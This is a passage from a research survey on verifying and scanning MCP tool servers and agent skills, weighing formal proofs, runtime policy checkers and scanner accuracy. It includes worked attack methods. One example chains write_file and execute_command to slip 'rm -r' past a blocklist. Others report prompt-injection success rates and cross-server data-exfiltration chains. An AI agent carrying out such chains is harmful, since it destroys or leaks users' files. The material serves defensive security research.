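They call whichever function of the `os` module the settings specify. It could be `listdir`, which lists a folder, or `remove`, which deletes a file. Without the settings, a sound analyser has to allow for every function in the module.

Metere accepts that skills with such code should not reach the highest level. The rule is sensible for a short script, but tool servers usually depend on large libraries, and Python and JavaScript libraries often look up functions by name or load code while running. Applying the rule to all that code would probably exclude most servers.

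Metere suggests building the analysis on Semgrep, CodeQL or the Python type checker Pyright, and describes abstract interpretation as the formal core of all three. That core doesn't guarantee that the tools are sound in practice. Hou and colleagues tested Semgrep and CodeQL on tool servers, and both missed most of the known flaws. The test used them for a different task, so it doesn't measure how well Metere's method would work, but it shows that a clean result from either tool is far from a proof. Similarly, d3banjan (2026) argues in *Lean 4 as a Soundness Oracle for Security Properties* that a clean result from a type checker means only that it found no violation under its own rules.

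As in taint analysis, the result also depends on how the analyser handles library functions. If it treats unknown functions as harmless and has no entry for `read_text`, it will report that the `pathlib` version of handler A reads no files.

Metere's released software is simpler than the methods in the paper. It searches scripts with regular expressions, checks calls at run time and enumerates traces one by one. It requires no data-flow engine, refinement-type checker or SMT solver, although the paper's worked example reports results from Semgrep and from Z3 at 100 steps. The soundness proof assumes a sound analyser, and Metere doesn't show that the regular expressions meet that assumption. The software treats `eval`, `exec` and dynamic imports as "any effect", but the paper's list of such constructs omits `getattr`.

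The enumerator couldn't reproduce the 100-step result by brute force either, because the example skill has three capabilities after the correction, which gives $4^{100}$ traces, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. The software identifies each search only by the declared capabilities and the step limit, so two skills with the same declarations would get the same search, whatever their scripts contain. The search therefore tests the runtime's rules for approving and logging calls rather than the scripts.

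Bhardwaj's SkillFortify uses abstract interpretation with four levels of access: none, read, write and admin. Bhardwaj proves that, within the model, a skill the analysis reports as safe cannot exceed its declared capabilities. This proof does not guarantee that the tool detects every malicious skill. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, it raised no false alarms, and its F1 score of 96.15 percent implies that it caught 250 of the malicious skills and missed 20. Tracing information flow detected no skills that pattern matching alone had missed.

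The theorem can still be true despite the 20 misses, because a malicious skill can do harm with capabilities it openly declares, and the software may not match the model exactly. So a skill can be "formally verified" and still be malicious, as those 20 were.

### Does containment catch handler A?

`read_note` has to read files, so its manifest would include file reading. Metere's definition compares only the names of capabilities, so handler A counts as contained even when it opens a private key.

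The script analysis can be stricter because it also compares file paths and network addresses. When the manifest allows reading only inside `/srv/notes`, handler A fails because it can read any file, and handler B passes if the analyser understands its folder check. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the manifest's narrow scope.

MCP servers don't have such a manifest. Bhardwaj points out that they declare the inputs of their tools but not the capabilities they need, so a server that offers to search files could also run shell commands. Someone has to write or infer the missing declaration. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes MCP-FSD, a scanner that uses each tool's description and configuration to infer what file access it should have. The scanner then runs the server with planted fake credentials to see whether harmful arguments expose them. This is testing rather than proof,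 but it addresses misuse that a broad "may read files" permission would allow.

Metere also assumes that the runtime can intercept every tool call. An MCP host observes each call its own model requests, but not what the handler does next. According to *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), local MCP servers are ordinary processes that usually run for the whole session. Unless the operating system confines the process, its code can open files or contact other machines without going through the host. Direct calls to a remote server also bypass the host.

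### Proofs about the software that approves calls

Researchers can verify a small program that approves or blocks an agent's actions, instead of verifying every server. Two projects from November 2026 do this in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a checker that inspects each tool call before it runs. Its rules can refer to earlier events, for instance to require that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. If the checker lacks information that a rule needs, it blocks the call. The team proved that every call the checker allows satisfies the written policy, for histories of any length.

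The guarantee holds in practice only if every call that matters passes through the checker and the checker has correct information about the outside world. For the notes server, a rule could require `path` to lead to a file inside the notes folder. This would protect handler A from a manipulated model, but not from an attacker who calls the server directly.

The team tested five language models on customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. The agents carried out at least 33 policy-violating calls without the checker and none with it, as expected from the proof. A language model also judged the sessions against the full written instructions. It found violations in 9.7 percent of sessions without the checker and 5.6 to 6.5 percent with it. The judge makes mistakes, and the formal policy covers only the instructions that a checker can enforce.

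On DTap, a benchmark for prompt injection, the table shows how often attacks and ordinary tasks succeeded.

| | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Agents completed far fewer ordinary tasks mainly because the policy in this test gave them no permission to change anything. Their success rate stayed the same on the telecom tasks, which required no changes. A proof guarantees that the checker follows its policy, but the policy can still be too strict to be useful or too loose to stop every attack.

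*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that run shell commands. Because it is hard to predict from a command's text which files the command will touch, the system runs it in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests and records what it does. It makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows all of them.

The policy can track sensitive data, so the system lets an agent upload a harmless `report.txt` but blocks the same command once the agent has copied a confidential inventory into that file. In Lean, a policy writer can prove a general rule about the policy, such as "no network access after reading a sensitive file". Such proofs typically use induction. They show that the rule holds at the start and that no single action can break it, so it holds after any sequence of actions, however long, which a bounded search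 can't guarantee.

The proof assumes that the operating system, the network proxy and the component that translates recorded activity into actions such as "copy" or "upload" work correctly. The team tested the translation component with generated inputs. In tests on coding tasks, the system stopped every attack within its scope, which excluded attacks that involved activity it couldn't trace, such as database queries, and attacks that broke no rule about the flow of data. It wrongly blocked 2.3 percent of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0 percent on another.

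### Formal models of the protocol

A proof about MCP itself would need a precise model of the protocol. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, offer one. (They are a different team from the one that compared MCP's SDKs.) They describe MCP as a combination of clients, a protocol, servers, data and the flow between them, and state what each part must do. The rule for servers is

$$\text{Execute}(t) \wedge \text{Yields}(t, r) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Verified}(t) \wedge \neg\text{Violates}(p, t, r).$$

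In words, if a server runs tool $t$ and gets response $r$, then $t$ must be a trusted tool with a valid signature, and $r$ must not break any safety constraint given the user's prompt $p$. The rule uses precise notation but loosely defined terms. "Violates" covers permissions, the model's safety rules and whether the response fits the request, and the paper gives no procedure for deciding this in every case. The team uses the rules to organize 17 types of attack and tests these attacks on real products, but it doesn't prove that any product follows the rules.

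Gaire and colleagues call for models in Tamarin or ProVerif, two tools for analyzing security protocols. These tools can prove, for any number of sessions, that a secret stays secret or that a message came from the right party, which would suit questions about MCP's access tokens. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, chose the modeling language TLA+ instead because they also wanted to study consent, logging and prompt injection. Its model checker, TLC, produces a step-by-step example of each violation, which they can turn into a test of real software.

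Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modeled five agent protocols in a later and larger study, *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*. Their MCP model has three sessions, three tools, eight messages and a limit of 12 operations. It violated seven of the nine properties they checked. When they tried to reproduce the violations in MCP's official SDK, five kinds of failure also appeared there.

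Many of these are missing safeguards rather than violations of the specification. For example, the model checker found that a credential could remain valid after its session closed, but the specification only recommended limiting a token's lifetime. The study used the November 2025 version of MCP, and the current version no longer has sessions.

The team does report one clear breach of the specification, which says that servers must sanitize tool outputs. Five texts with planted instructions passed through the SDK unchanged. The finding is correct, but it's hard to say what a compliant SDK would do, because a tool that returns a web page or a note has to return its text, and no known filter can reliably remove every instruction that might influence a model.

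The properties that passed did so only within the 12-operation limit, and Zheng and colleagues warn that their results are not proofs for unbounded systems. The violations are stronger evidence because someone can replay them, although Zheng and Zhang note that an error in the model can produce a false violation.

### How much researchers have proved about deployed servers

There appears to be no published proof that the complete code of any widely used MCP server has even one important security property. The machine-checked proofs described here concern a web framework's path check and two programs that supervise agents, and the studies of MCP itself have mostly produced counterexamples. Gaire and colleagues describe formal verification for MCP as a largely open problem.

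The source code of the Rust package *lean-ctx 3.7.3*, available on Docs.rs, registers a Lean proof named `pathjail_no_escape` for the claim that the package's path check prevents directory traversal. A user would still have to find the proof, check it and confirm that it describes the code that runs before relying on that claim.

Experience with other software suggests that verifying a whole server would take considerable work. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon replaced a service that decides who may access what. The engineers first had to work out a formal specification from the old service. They wrote a new version suited to verification, proved it correct, generated ordinary code from it and tested that code under realistic conditions.

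Pereira, Klenze and colleagues verified an Internet router, proving security properties of both its network protocol and the code that implements it. An equivalent result for MCP would need to connect a proof about the protocol to proofs about a particular host and server. A small handler such as B would be much easier to verify, and a proof of its folder check would rule out one of the most common flaws in tool servers.

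Such a proof would apply to only one version of the code. Shen and colleagues point out that MCP has no built-in way for a client to check that a server's code hasn't changed since approval, and that some servers load parts of their code while running. Metere's runtime repeats its checks each time it loads a skill, so it can detect changed files. With a remote server, the user must trust the operator to run the verified version.

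## Flaws that arise only when tools are combined

Someone could prove that every handler on a server follows its own rules and still have an unsafe server, because an agent can use one tool to get around a check in another. Suppose a server offers these two tools:

```python
FORBIDDEN = {"rm", "shutdown", "mkfs"}

def write_file(name, text):
    with open(os.path.join("/srv/work", os.path.basename(name)), "w") as f:
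        f.write(text)

def execute_command(command):
    if FORBIDDEN & set(command.split()):
        raise ValueError("forbidden command")
    return subprocess.run(command, shell=True, cwd="/srv/work",
                          capture_output=True).stdout
```

The author wants agents to run commands but not delete files, so `execute_command` rejects any command that contains the word `rm`. An attacker who can steer the agent has it use `write_file` to save a script named `tidy.sh` with the line `rm -r /srv/notes`, then use `execute_command` to run `sh tidy.sh`. Both calls are allowed, because `write_file` accepts any text in its folder and `sh tidy.sh` does not contain the word `rm`, but together they delete the notes. *Agent Smith in Action* reports a confirmed tool chain of this form.

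A call graph, which shows which functions call each other, has no arrow between these two handlers. Only a file on disk connects them, and the model or the user decides at runtime to create that file and then run it. A taint search of `execute_command` would trace `command` to `subprocess.run` along a path that includes the check against the list of forbidden words. Whether that list works as a sanitizer depends on the agent's other tools, which a search within one handler doesn't consider.

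*Runaway Reaction* (2026) states formally that if two agent skills are safe together, each is safe alone. The reverse doesn't hold, because combining them adds arrangements such as "read, then send" that neither skill has by itself.

### Labeling tools by what they can do

One way to search for chains is to label each tool with its capabilities and warn about dangerous combinations. Invariant Labs (2025) introduced this as "toxic flow analysis". The company argues that a security analysis has to consider every subset of an agent's tools, because the agent may combine them in any way. A set of 20 tools has more than a million subsets. Labels make the task manageable because the scanner only has to look for sequences that connect, for example, untrusted content, sensitive data and a way to send data out.

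munio sorts tools into 17 capability categories and applies 16 rules for dangerous flows, plus a list of 26 known dangerous combinations. One rule warns when a server has a tool that reads files and another that sends messages. In its scan of 763 servers, munio found 7,425 such flows on about 350 servers, or roughly 21 per affected server. That doesn't require 21 separate problems. A server with seven tools that read data and three that send it has 21 pairs.

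Many useful tasks also require both reading data and sending it somewhere. An assistant that emails a summary of a report does both, as does a coding agent that reads a project and posts a bug report. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often a scanner of this type raises a warning. They labeled 1,520 skills from the ClawHub registry using a set of eight capabilities and defined ten forbidden combinations of those capabilities. More than half the skills contained a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 formed 211,575 pairs, and the scanner flagged 47,075 of them, or 22 percent.

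At that rate, ten skills picked at random from the 651 would form 45 pairs, and the scanner would flag ten of those pairs on average. Nearly any agent with many skills would trigger the warning, so it is little help in identifying which agents are in danger.

Wang and colleagues then checked 200 flagged combinations. Two language models assessed them, and a person made the final decision. Weighted by how common each combination was, about 18 percent were real risks. For file reading plus network access, by far the most common combination, only 2 out of 20 were. Poor labels explain part of this low rate. The scanner assigned labels using regular expressions, and its labels for file reading agreed with a language model's labels barely more often than chance. The reviewer also saw the models' assessments and never overruled them when they agreed, so the 18 percent isn't a fully independent human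 judgment.

### What a flagged pair asserts

In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) classify findings based only on descriptions. They call a flaw "necessary" if every program that fits the evidence has it, and "plausible" if at least one does.

Suppose the notes server gains a `send_email` tool. If the descriptions are accurate, the agent can now email a note to an outsider. This risk is necessary because it exists whichever handler the server uses, but emailing notes is also probably why the user wanted both tools. Emailing a private key is only plausible, because it works with handler A and fails with handler B. The labels "reads files" and "sends messages" are the same for both handlers.

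Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, break the risk of a path $\pi$ in a given situation $h$ into two factors:

$$r_\pi(h) = a_\pi(h) \times q_\pi(h).$$

Here $a$ is the probability that the agent follows the path, and $q$ is the probability of harm if it does. A flagged pair indicates only that the path might exist, not how large $a$ or $q$ is.

In one part of Xie and colleagues' benchmark, attacks almost never succeeded when the agent had a single skill, but succeeded in up to 33.6 percent of trials when it could combine skills. The team built these skills to demonstrate the effect, so the figure doesn't apply to pairs from a registry. In a control test, Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a program. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, but in only 11 of 18 with a flagged pair installed. Installing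 the pair gives an agent the means to do harm, but in this test it didn't make the models more likely to comply.

Labels can also miss a chain. Xie and colleagues describe cases in which one skill writes an advisory review and the agent later treats it as permission. Such reviews raised the rate of risky approvals from 15.7 to 27.0 percent. No secret moves from a reading tool to a sending tool here, so a rule that looks for that combination of capabilities would not match.

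Flagging a pair of capabilities is most informative when few ordinary tasks need both. munio has a rule for agents that can fetch untrusted content and also change their own safety settings, for instance by turning off approvals. A user who sees that warning has good reason to remove one of the tools. But munio gives all its combination findings a confidence of 0.7 to 0.9, and the audit by Wang and colleagues suggests that the chance of a real risk may be far lower for the common read-and-send pairs.

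### SCAN-MCP: building a graph from the code

SCAN-MCP, the system described in *Agent Smith in Action*, reads the handlers and tries to reconstruct the links missing from the call graph. It works through each server in six steps.

1. It matches each tool to its handler. In its main scan, it couldn't do this for 10.7 percent of the tools.
2. It extracts a code slice, which contains the handler and the project's own functions that the handler calls, directly or through others. For a library function, the slice records only the call and its arguments.
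3. A language model summarizes the slice and proposes sources and sinks from a fixed list, such as "untrusted user input" and "command execution". The prompt asks it to cite code for each one.
4. For every ordered pair of tools, the model judges whether the first could pass data to the second, perhaps through a file or a database, or create a condition that the second needs. It sees only the tools' names and summaries at this point. Each link it proposes becomes an edge in a graph.
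5. Ordinary code searches the graph for chains that pass six gates.
6. The model receives the code slices for a surviving chain and writes an attack, with specific inputs and an effect that someone could observe. The chain then counts as a reported finding.

The table applies the gates to the example with the deletion script.

| Gate | Requirement | `write_file`, then `execute_command` |
|---|---|---|
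| 1 | The model proposed a link between the tools | a saved script can feed a command |
| 2 | The chain starts at a tool with an untrusted source | the caller supplies the text |
| 3 | It ends at a tool with a dangerous sink | the tool runs commands |
| 4 | The tools form a connected path, with none repeated | two different tools, one edge |
| 5 | At least one edge carries data | the script |
| 6 | There are at most three edges, so at most four tools | one edge |

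The gates are deterministic, so the same graph always produces the same chains. But the graph comes from a model's judgments, and gate 1 checks only the model's answers. Under the published rules, `read_note` followed by `send_email` should pass all six gates with either handler. SCAN-MCP improves on capability labels mainly in the last step, where the model has to write a specific attack and has access to handler B's folder check.

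The limits on repetition and length keep the search manageable, but real attacks can exceed them. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes a way to make a file disappear with six calls to five of that server's tools, using one of them twice.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) searches in the opposite direction. It first finds tools whose inputs can reach a dangerous operation, then works backward to tools that could supply those inputs. It links two tools if the output of one fits an argument of the other, or if one saves data that the other can later read or run. A language model then discards chains that no realistic task would need. *ChainFuzzer* found 2,388 candidate chains in 20 agent applications. Wu and colleagues checked 200 by hand and found that every link was real in 183 of them.

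A chain with real links may not be a flaw. Later testing confirmed 302 flaws that required several tools, about one for every eight candidates. The realism filter may also discard chains that an attacker could use, since an attacker's instructions don't have to resemble a sensible task.

### The chains that analysts confirmed

SCAN-MCP examined 10,121 servers and reported 27,123 findings, of which 8,422 were tool chains. Many reports overlap, and grouping chains that share a code version, final tool and type of flaw reduces their number to 6,848. The analysts tested only a small sample, so most of the findings are unconfirmed.

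The sample was 100 servers, chosen at random in proportion to their sources and programming languages. SCAN-MCP reported 20 chains on them, and analysts reproduced the predicted effect for 19 in an isolated virtual machine. They then tried to produce each of the 19 effects with only the last tool in the chain, starting from the same state and with the same privileges, and failed every time.

That control matters because a report can include tools that the attack doesn't need. In the example above, the command `find /srv/notes -delete` would delete the notes in a single call without using a forbidden word. The list of forbidden words is therefore flawed even without `write_file`, and a tester who overlooked this would blame the combination of tools. The analysts tried repeated and encoded inputs as well as ordinary ones, which makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

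The 95 percent precision is uncertain. Even if the 20 reports were independent, 19 confirmed chains would be compatible with a true precision of about 75 percent. They may not be independent, because the 19 chains came from only nine servers and several may share a cause. The sample also contained no chain reports from servers with 50 or more tools, which supplied 31 percent of the chain reports in the full scan. Multiplying 8,422 by 0.95 would therefore be a mistake. A safer summary is that nine of the 100 sampled servers had at least one confirmed chain.

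In one confirmed chain, an agent using a popular browser-control server opens an attacker's website, clicks its button for choosing a file, and uploads a private file from the user's computer. Each of these steps is a normal function of such a server. The server's maintainers initially considered the report out of scope, but about two weeks later they fixed the flaw by changing how just one of the three tools, the upload tool, handles file paths.

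### What the filters discard

The study also tested versions of SCAN-MCP with parts removed, on the same 100 servers.

| Version | Single-tool reports confirmed | Chain reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 |
| Without code slices | 46 of 215 | none reported |
| Without evidence filters | 141 of 423 | 27 of 96 |
| Without links between tools | 105 of 130 | none reported |
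| Language model alone, reading the repository | 58 of 118 | 6 of 8 |

Removing the links between tools was bound to eliminate the chains, so we learn little from that row. Removing the code slices also eliminated every chain, which is more informative because it suggests that the model needs a compact view of each tool before it can connect them.

The evidence filters, which are separate from the six gates, reject proposals that lack supporting code, partly by checking for known dangerous operations. They greatly improve precision, but they also discarded 44 flaws that analysts confirmed, eight of them chains. The full system therefore found 19 of at least 27 real chains, a recall of no more than 70 percent. Recall could be much lower, because neither version can report a chain that the model never proposed.

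Finding the eight extra chains meant checking 76 more reports, or between nine and ten per chain. A registry with thousands of servers would probably keep the filters. A company about to connect one server to its production systems might reasonably turn them off and read every report.

### Chains across servers

SCAN-MCP looks for chains within a single server, but a host usually connects an agent to several. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, studied attacks that need three capabilities: bringing in outside text, reading private data and sending data out. A language model and human reviewers marked 5,666 of 12,230 tools as potentially risky based on their descriptions. Running the tools confirmed a relevant capability in 1,062. Part of the difference arose because some tools needed accounts or outside services that the team couldn't set up.

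Only 2 of the 1,360 servers had all three capabilities, but 128 could bring in outside text, 155 could read private data and 96 could send data out. These servers can be combined in about 1.9 million ways to supply all three capabilities, counting the few in which one server supplies more than one. No registry could test every combination, and a clean result for each server separately would not rule out flaws in most of them.

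Zhao and colleagues built ten chains, nine of which crossed servers, and tried each ten times in Cursor with automatic execution. Nine chains stole data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked joined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The team attributes the failure to how little these tools have to do with each other, which gives some support to ChainFuzzer's realism filter. The team also tried one chain on several models from 2025. It failed every time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but usually succeeded on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

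A chain across servers can also run commands, not just leak data. Cyata found that Anthropic's Git server would create a repository in any folder it could reach. An agent that also had the Filesystem server could write settings into that repository, and Git would then run a command from those settings, even though neither server offered a tool for running commands. Anthropic first classified Cyata's report as merely informative and accepted it only after Cyata showed more serious effects. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), the maintainers removed the tool that created repositories because the server was meant only for existing ones.

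A scanner can look for such combinations on the user's own machine, where the list of installed servers is known. Invariant Labs' MCP-scan does this, as does a munio command that compares saved tool lists from several servers. Both can work without the servers' code, but they have the weaknesses of capability labels. munio's command can also draft a vulnerability report for the CVE register. Two ordinary tools can trigger a warning even if neither contains a mistake, so a draft should be filed only after someone has reproduced an attack.

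*Trivial Trojans* (2025), which demonstrates how financial data can be stolen across servers, recommends that each server declare at installation which other servers it needs to interact with. A scanner could then report only undeclared data flows, which would remove many warnings about intended combinations. The host would still have to enforce the declarations, because the agent carries the data between servers.

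## How scanner reports compare with confirmed flaws and live servers

Scanners warn about nearly every public MCP server, and most of these warnings are probably wrong. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) gathered 64,611 different servers and found that existing scanners rate 96.89 percent of servers as risky. When the team checked a sample of the warnings by hand, fewer than half were right.

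### Warnings on almost every server

Chen and colleagues built their collection, MCPZoo, by having language-model agents turn published source code into running programs. The agents worked out what environment each server needed, then tried to start it and fix any errors. A server counted as running once it had exchanged real protocol messages, and more than 37,288 did, about 58 percent. The agents had to infer settings that an operator would normally choose, so some repaired servers may behave differently from the same servers in actual use.

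A warning that applies to almost every server tells a user almost nothing. Suppose that 5 percent of servers are flawed and that the scanners flag every one of them. The share of flawed servers among those flagged is then

$$\frac{0.05}{0.9689} \approx 0.052,$$

so a warning raises the chance of a flaw from 5 percent to 5.2 percent.

Combining several scanners can produce such a figure even if none of them is terrible. If five scanners each flagged half of all servers at random, and a single warning made a server "risky", together they would flag 97 percent. Adding a sixth scanner could raise that share but not lower it.

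The manual check measured the share of warnings that were correct, and a server can have several warnings, so halving the 96.89 percent doesn't give the share of servers that are flawed. A server with four independent warnings, each 40 percent likely to be correct, has an 87 percent chance of at least one real problem. But the correct warnings could also be concentrated in a small group of servers, so the two figures are consistent with a wide range of shares of flawed servers.

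Chen and colleagues also reported that the scanners' results were clearly inconsistent with one another. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) gives another example. Schipper's own scanner covers 74,101 servers and puts 63 percent of them in its lowest risk band. Schipper considers both this figure and the 96.89 percent honest, and attributes the gap to different views of which claims a scan can justify. In Schipper's view, most scanner findings are heuristic, and scanner reports almost never indicate when nobody has read the source code, so a server with unread code looks the same as one that passed a code review.

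### Five scanners on the same 100 servers

*Agent Smith in Action* gives a more controlled comparison. Its team ran four other scanners on the 100 servers used to test SCAN-MCP and applied the same standard for confirming flaws to every report. The "language model alone" was the model SCAN-MCP uses for reasoning, working directly from the repository. The table covers flaws in single tools.

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Precision | Confirmed flaws that SCAN-MCP also found | Confirmed flaws that SCAN-MCP missed |
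|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% | 22 | 5 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 37% | 27 | 43 |
| Cisco's scanner, behavioral mode | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Language model alone | 118 | 58 | 49% | 14 | 44 |
| SCAN-MCP | 130 | 105 | 81% | | |

The scanners made different kinds of mistakes. Semgrep flagged dangerous functions that no caller could reach or that the surrounding code made harmless. AI-Infra-Guard reported ordinary error messages as information leaks. Cisco's scanner misread a harmless use of an API key and attributed a fragment of code to a tool that the server didn't offer.

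Cisco's zero is weak evidence about its other modes. The behavioral mode reports only mismatches between a tool's code and its description, but its two reports still seem very few. Shi, Zhang and colleagues' program flagged about 10 percent of tools for such mismatches, which would be about 75 of the 754 tools in this sample. Many of those mismatches would be harmless, however, and that study covered only Python servers.

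SCAN-MCP's lead in precision is large, but the test may favor it somewhat. Its reports give analysts a specific attack to try and a predicted effect. Semgrep points to a line of code, so analysts have to devise the attack themselves, and a real flaw could go unconfirmed if they don't find the right one. On the other hand, analysts couldn't test some of SCAN-MCP's unconfirmed reports because a login or storage service was unavailable, so a few of those may be right too.

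### What the overlaps imply about recall

The other scanners' confirmed findings set an upper limit on SCAN-MCP's recall, even though nobody knows how many flaws the 100 servers contain. SCAN-MCP confirmed 105 single-tool flaws, and the language model alone confirmed 44 that SCAN-MCP missed. There are therefore at least 149, and

$$\text{recall} \le \frac{105}{105 + 44} \approx 70\%.$$

AI-Infra-Guard found 43 flaws that SCAN-MCP missed, and Semgrep found 5. If none of these were among the language model's 44, the total would rise to 197 and the limit would fall to 53 percent. But the team matched findings partly by category, so it could have counted the same flaw twice if two scanners put it in different categories. In that case the real limit is somewhat higher.

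Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later count how many in a second catch have marks. If two scanners with $n_1$ and $n_2$ confirmed flaws have $m$ in common, the same reasoning gives an estimated total of

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Pairing SCAN-MCP with Semgrep gives an estimated total of 129 flaws, which puts SCAN-MCP's estimated recall at 81 percent. The estimates are 272 flaws and 39 percent recall when it is paired with AI-Infra-Guard, and 435 flaws and 24 percent recall when it is paired with the language model alone.

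The method assumes that each scanner has the same chance of finding every flaw. Estimates this far apart suggest that the assumption is wrong. Semgrep and SCAN-MCP probably both find the obvious calls to dangerous functions, which lowers the estimated total. The language model alone may be reporting kinds of problems that SCAN-MCP's filters discard, which would raise it. I wouldn't treat any of the three estimates as a measurement, but they suggest that a recall near the 70 percent limit is optimistic.

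The overlaps also help in deciding which scanner to add to SCAN-MCP. The language model alone would give reviewers up to 104 more reports to read and 44 more real flaws, or between two and three reports per flaw. AI-Infra-Guard would add about four reports per additional flaw, and Semgrep about 24.

### The 253 flaws reported in October 2026

*ToFu* describes the fuzzer that keeps its calls within a tool's schema. Its team tested 3,405 tools on 273 open-source servers and verified 253 flaws. These affected 343 tools on 118 servers, so some flaws must affect more than one tool. Divya (2026) publicized the findings in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*.

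The fuzzer tests whether a tool keeps the promises in its own description. It works in four steps.

1. It reads the tool's name, description and schema.
2. A language model matches each argument to suitable checks from a collection of 74. Each check specifies harmful inputs, the rule they should not be able to break, and what would show that they had broken it.
3. The fuzzer generates many variations of these inputs, all valid under the schema, and calls the tool with them.
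4. If it can observe the program from inside, it records which files, processes and network addresses the program uses. Otherwise it looks at whether the tool accepted an input that it should have refused.

The language model doesn't decide whether a flaw exists. That depends on the recorded behavior and the rule.

According to its description, `read_note` returns a note from the notes folder. When the fuzzer sends `../../etc/passwd`, it should record handler A opening a file outside that folder. It should also detect the `pathlib` version, which the pattern rules missed, because it records the file being opened rather than the name of the function. Handler B raises an error, so it passes.

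Testing from outside is less certain. Handler B accepts `../notes/shopping.txt` because the path leads back into the folder. A check that expects a tool to refuse every path containing `../` would wrongly flag the handler.

*ToFu* can find flaws that taint analysis misses, such as a tool that contacts an address outside its documented list, even if no scanner lists that operation as a sink. But it checks tools against their descriptions, so like DCIChecker it can miss a dangerous tool that is described accurately. As Divya points out, the study shows that tools violate their documented limits, but this doesn't establish that every installation is exploitable.

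The team treats every valid argument as a possible attack, and an experiment it ran supports this. An attacker wrote text in the format that an agent framework uses for tool calls and asked the model to repeat it. The framework then ran the repeated text as if it were a real call. The attack worked in all six frameworks the team tested, including LangGraph and CrewAI.

### Why the counts disagree

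Four studies of public MCP servers report the following numbers of confirmed flaws.

| Study or system | Servers or repositories examined | Confirmed flaws | Flaws per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Smith in Action*, checked sample | 100 | 124 | 124 |
| *ToFu* | 273 | 253 | 93 |
| MCP-BiFlow | 15,452 | 118 | 0.8 |
| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 | 106 | 0.3 |

The highest rate is more than 400 times the lowest. Part of the gap comes from effort, since a team can examine 100 servers much more closely than 40,000, and the two large scans certainly missed flaws. The rest comes from differences in what each study examined and what it counted as a flaw.

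Scanners that examine different artefacts will give different results even when each is correct about what it read. Results published under one product's name can differ for the same reason. Cisco's YARA rules and language-model judge, which read tool lists or other metadata, raised many warnings in tests by King and colleagues and in VIPER-MCP. Cisco's behavioral mode, which also reads code, made two reports on 100 servers.

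An older experiment shows how much a scanner can miss when it reads only one artefact. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a generator that assembled 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, from parts such as descriptions, configuration and start-up code. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan detected four of the servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions. Most of the servers used other kinds of attack, so better text analysis would have helped detect only some of those it missed.

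The studies also disagree about whether a dangerous capability is a flaw. VIPER-MCP leaves out tools that are dangerous by design, while *Agent Smith in Action* assumes an attacker who may call any tool and reports overly broad file access as a problem. SpiderRating notes that in its own results, database servers receive more SQL injection warnings and shell tools more command injection warnings, which inflates the counts for those categories.

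The remaining source of disagreement is the standard of proof. For the notes server, five reasonable standards give different results for the same two handlers.

| What counts as a real flaw | Handler A | Handler B |
|---|---|---|
| The schema accepts a dangerous path (munio's "exploitable" tier) | yes | yes |
| A reviewer sees a way to exploit the code | yes | no |
| The same, but generally excluding servers on the user's own machine (Oliveira and Fiser) | only on a remote server | no |
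| A test call returns a file from outside the folder | yes | no |
| A tester gets an agent to make that call (VIPER-MCP) | depends on the model | no |

SpiderRating proposes fixes to the servers' maintainers and treats an accepted fix as proof that the finding was right. Maintainers accepted 6 of the 17 proposed fixes. Their judgment is useful because they know what the code is supposed to do, but they might turn down a correct fix for lack of time or accept an unnecessary one because it does no harm.

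A total is easy to misread if the standard for counting a flaw isn't stated next to it. The 27,123 findings reported in *Agent Smith in Action* are proposed attacks, while VIPER-MCP's 106 confirmed flaws are attacks that succeeded.

### What published files leave out

Operators may run something other than the published code, so *Exposed by Design* tested servers on the public internet in July 2026. It identified 640 working MCP servers from eleven sources, including package registries and records of website certificates. It tested 414 of them and found 68 flaws judged worth reporting, about 16 per 100 servers.

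A tester who doesn't own a server has to avoid causing damage, so the evidence is often indirect. One test for SSRF asked a server to fetch the address that supplies credentials on Amazon's cloud service. The response took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to reach the address, which it should have refused to do, but doesn't show that an attacker could obtain credentials. A test for a database flaw compared response sizes and kept none of the data.

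Some of the flaws would be hard to find from a tool's schema. Several servers allowed path traversal through a cursor, the marker a client sends back to get the next page of a long list. A cursor isn't a tool argument, so a schema check wouldn't examine it, and a taint search that starts only from tool arguments wouldn't trace it.

Of the tested servers, 91.8 percent did not use OAuth, the standard that MCP adopted for authorization. Some may use another login method, and others may be intentionally open, such as a server that searches public documentation. Servers that require a login are also harder for an outsider to test, so open servers are probably overrepresented among the 414. The 687 tools that could run shell commands without access control are more worrying, since few operators would knowingly offer that to strangers.

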